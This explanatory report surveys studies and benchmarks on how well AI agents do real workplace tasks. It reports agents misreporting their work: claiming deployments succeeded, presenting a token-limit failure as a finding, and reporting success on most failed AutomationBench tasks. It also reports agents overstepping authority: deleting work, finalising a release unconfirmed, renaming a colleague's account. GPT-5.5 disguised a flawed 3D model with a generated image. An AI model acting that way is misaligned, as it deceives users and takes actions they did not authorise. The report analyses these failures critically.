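Epoch removed one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, and the group now partly automates that step. The scores therefore slightly understate how much of Epoch's work the models can do.

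In November, Hong tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders, and graded their work by hand. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Even Fable 5.2 didn't reach the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

The two leaders score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index would not have predicted the 17-point gap. If both models had the accounts and briefing that Epoch supplied in October, missing access doesn't explain the gap. Chance might explain part of it if the test was as small as October's.

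On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so telling a model to review its own draft may not improve the draft much.

### An experiment with too few tokens

One of the October tasks was a small pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text each model could produce (the token budget), so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

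An error like this can change the conclusion of an experiment. Suppose a model would get 80% of the questions right with enough tokens, but the token limit cuts off 22% of its runs at random. Its score falls to 0.78 × 80%, or about 62%. In practice, the limit would mostly cut off models that think longer, so a stronger model could rank below a weaker one.

A better tool could have prevented this mistake. The program that ran the experiment could have printed a warning when an answer hit the limit, or raised the limit automatically, and Astra could probably have written such a check in a few lines. But Astra had reported that the runs had no answers, and it could probably have found the cause by opening a few of them to see where they stopped. The agents in Mehta's experiment repaired their containers once someone showed them the error, whereas Astra had the evidence and misinterpreted it.

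Missing context is a better excuse for Astra's mistake than missing tools. A researcher who has made this mistake once will check the budget next time, and one line in the briefing could have warned Astra. But the next pilot experiment may have a different flaw, and nobody can list every flaw in advance. A competent researcher who finds that a fifth of her runs are blank will suspect her own setup without being told to.

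### What developers correct

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) examines the mistakes developers notice while working with an agent. It covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026.

To find the mistakes, GPT-5.4 read each full session and looked for places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. For instance, a developer might ask for pagination, get a page that scrolls forever, and reply that they wanted separate pages. The model had to quote the conversation as evidence for each case. In a second pass, it discarded cases that the quotations didn't support, which cut the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining cases and judged 93% to be genuine.

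The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of failure occurred. The shares add up to more than 100% because one case can involve several kinds. The last column is a rough judgement based on the failure descriptions and does not come from the study.

| What the agent did | Share of cases | Would more tools or access help? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | Rarely, because it already had the instruction |
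| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Rarely, though asking a question often would |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Sometimes, if it had no way to check the result |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Sometimes, if it couldn't run the code |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Sometimes, if it couldn't see the logs or settings |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | No, and less access might |
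| Ran malformed commands or used wrong paths | 2.9% | Often |

When agents misreported their work, they typically claimed to be finished before they were. They said that uploads, tests or deployments had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed otherwise. An agent with a way to check the deployment might have avoided this, but so might one that said it hadn't checked.

Tang and colleagues also labelled the causes. The most common, at 36.5%, was failing to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. Unclear instructions accounted for 15.4%, acting before looking at enough of the project for 11.1%, and losing track of earlier context for 4.3%. None of their categories is a missing tool or permission. One agent declined to take a screenshot although it had Playwright, which can take screenshots.

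However, the cause was unclear from the log in 26.9% of cases, so missing tools could have caused some of these failures. Unclear causes were especially common when agents wrote faulty code or misreported their work. The cause labels are also uncertain, since GPT-5.4's labels matched the final human labels only 72% of the time.

The method probably misses most failures caused by missing permissions. If an agent says it can't deploy the fix and the developer deploys it instead, the developer has nothing to correct. Developers may also never ask an agent to do a job for which it lacks access. The study shows what goes wrong when agents can act, but not how many jobs a missing login prevents. It also leaves out mistakes that developers fixed silently. The developers had all chosen to publish their sessions, so the study includes little of companies' private work.

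### When more access does more damage

In 90.5% of the 16,118 cases that Tang and colleagues found, the developer lost only time and trust. Only 11 cases caused damage that was hard to undo, and in most of those the agent exceeded its authority. For example, one agent finalised a release without confirmation, and another rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work.

The sessions came from code editors, where developers usually work closely with the agent, and from the command line, where agents tend to get broader jobs. Command-line agents broke explicit instructions in 49.5% of cases, compared with 32.3% for agents in editors, but they wrote faulty code in only 8.5%, compared with 22.9%. When command-line agents caused damage, it affected something outside the project 7.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% in editors. The two settings involved different agents and different work,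 so access alone may not explain these differences. But a firm would reasonably worry about giving release permissions to an agent that sometimes ignores instructions.

Failures per message fell over the period. Faulty code also made up a shrinking share of failures, while violated instructions and false reports made up a growing share. Tang and colleagues suggest that this may be because training rewards code that passes tests, while honest reporting and obedience to a developer's rules are harder to measure.

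Failures also tended to recur. When a session had a failure, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Malformed commands and wrong paths were the most likely to recur, which suggests that nobody had repaired the environment or written down the right command. Better tools or notes could fix these errors with little effort, but such errors make up only 2.9% of the cases.

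### Freelance projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human experts compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. Scale Labs, which helped develop the index, lists Claude Fable 5 first on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, with acceptable work on 15.8% of projects. The best agent at launch, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5%.

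Few of the projects are software development. Many involve architecture, 3D design, video or audio, so the index is only indirect evidence about software jobs. It also excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, and every agent receives a written brief and all the necessary files, so the index leaves out much of what makes the Auckland email difficult.

The top score rose because both the models and their scaffolds improved. The original agents could use a command line or a simulated desktop, and had extra tools for making images, speech and video. The newer ones ran in products such as Claude Code and Codex, with the added ability to operate graphical programs, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

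Two of the newer results help separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and Fable 5 scored 15.8%. If both ran in the same improved scaffold, as seems likely, the model accounts for the 7.5-point difference, which is more than half of the total rise since launch. We can't divide the earlier rise from 2.5% to 8.3% this way, because the model and scaffold both changed.

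Fable 5's score is slightly uncertain. The Decoder reports 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would still have scored 14.6%.

In the original tests, 45.6% of the failed projects were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, and 17.6% had technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files. Some projects had more than one of these problems. The technical faults look most like a tooling problem, but a weak design can also come from poor software or from an agent not knowing how to use it.

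On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 disguised a flawed 3D model with an attractive picture that supposedly showed the model but came from an image generator. AI judges often missed problems like this and rated GPT-5.5 almost three times too highly. To find such flaws, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and current agents are poor at using such programs. An agent checking its own design will have the same difficulty.

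### A simulated company with colleagues

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test of what agents do with an employee's access. The test simulated a small software firm with a code host, shared files, a project planner and a chat service. Language models played the colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The agent had a browser, a code editor and a command line, and could ask colleagues for facts missing from its instructions.

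The firm's 175 tasks include software development, project management, personnel and finance. The best agent, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of them. The agent earns points for reaching checkpoints within a task, and Xu and colleagues combine these into a second score:

partial score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

Gemini's partial score averaged 39.3%, which corresponds to about 48% of the points on an average task. Since it earned all the points on the tasks it completed, it earned only about a quarter of the points on the tasks it failed.

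Chat and office files gave the agents the most trouble. They did better on software tasks than on administration and finance, which most people would find easier. Three of the failures show how differently access can matter:

- **A pop-up window.** Agents that read web pages as text couldn't close a welcome message in the file-sharing program. Agents that could see the screen had less trouble with it. This is a tooling failure.
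- **An introduction.** An agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi from the frontend team. The agent never wrote to her and treated the task as finished, although it had both her name and a working chat account.
- **A false name.** An agent that couldn't find the right person in the chat service renamed another user to match. It had more access than it needed, and a firm should not let a new employee do this.

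Scores have since risen. In Mak and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 67% on nearly the same set of tasks. These figures may not be directly comparable with Gemini's 30.3%, because the two teams may have counted partly finished tasks differently.

*TheMCPCompany* (2025) adds a large set of tools for the simulated firm's four services. Such tools could prevent failures like the one with the pop-up window, but they would do little for an agent that knows whom to contact and has a chat account, yet doesn't send the message. More tools won't necessarily help with the other tasks either, since Mak and colleagues' agents did better with a command line than with 60 ready-made tools.

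Agents may no longer be so weak at chat. At OpenAI, they completed an estimated 69% of communication tasks between August and October 2026, compared with 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. These tasks differ from those in the simulated firm, but they come from a real workplace.

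### Work spread across many applications and files

TheAgentCompany's tasks are clearer than most real requests, and its services don't include email or releases to paying customers. AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, has newer results for work that spans several business applications. An agent passes a task only if everything the benchmark checks is correct at the end. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 53.9%, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 41.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

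When agents failed at this work, they usually reported success. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes an analysis of older models in which GPT-5.4 reported success in 84% of its failures, Opus in 72% and Gemini in 91%. An agent with permission to change a record can usually read it back to see whether the change worked. If these agents could do this, most of the false reports came from not checking or from checking badly.

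Other tests measure how well agents find facts that a firm already has. In AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of projects that would last several weeks, the facts are scattered across thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that required combining several sources.

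An agent at the invoicing firm could make the same mistake if the ban on month-end releases was in one email and the date of the next release was in another. It would have access to both emails and could find each with a search program, but it would still have to connect the two facts.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the AI industry, reported similarly low scores in November. Its benchmark GDPx puts models in simulated workplaces in eleven fields, including software, usually for up to eight hours. The best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. One finance task requires searching about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. A junior employee would have to do this search too, although GDPx's low overall score also reflects how hard expert work is.

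### The report that agents are already capable engineers

Some people who use the newest models every day are much more favourable. In September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space called GPT-6 Astra one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers in their own right". The newsletter's writers had early access and used more than 20 billion tokens on their own projects. They reported that Astra could train models, label data, read logs, manage other agents, and deploy and debug whole systems in one attempt.

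Within about a month they had built a dozen tools for themselves, including replacements for four products they had been paying for. They also built an incomplete but working substitute for GitHub and Vercel, services that store code and put websites online, and trained a program to play a complicated board game. They put the cost of one agent at about $6 an hour (33 tokens a second at $50 per million tokens is $5.94). They often ran 20 to 50 agents at once, which would cost roughly $120 to $300 an hour at that rate.

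This is evidence that agents can complete whole projects, including deployment, but it doesn't show how often they do. The writers chose the projects and judged the results themselves, without counting failures or comparing the agents with human engineers. They also owned the projects, so they could grant any permission, supply any missing fact and decide when the work was good enough. An agent at the invoicing firm would need several people to do those things.

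Much of the work they describe has also gone well for agents elsewhere. They compare Astra to a junior engineer who monitors training runs, finds problems and restarts the runs, and the agents at OpenAI were also good at monitoring training runs. At Epoch, however, Astra misread its own pilot experiment. Both reports can be right if Astra is good at keeping an experiment running but worse at interpreting the results.

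Anthropic has described an even larger project. According to Hindustan Times, one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system, starting from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a system that starts on a laptop and has windows, a login screen and permanent file storage. That would be very hard to explain if agents were simply poor programmers. But because the project started from nothing, there was no old code to misunderstand, no existing customers and no colleague whose unwritten rules the agents had to learn.

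GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model that Latent Space tested, has been received less favourably. Mowshowitz wrote in November, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative, though some people liked it. He thought it was very useful to people who could arrange the work so that it didn't need much wisdom. Latent Space's writers could do that because they knew what they wanted and could correct the agent, whereas the customer in Auckland knows only that some invoices are a day out.
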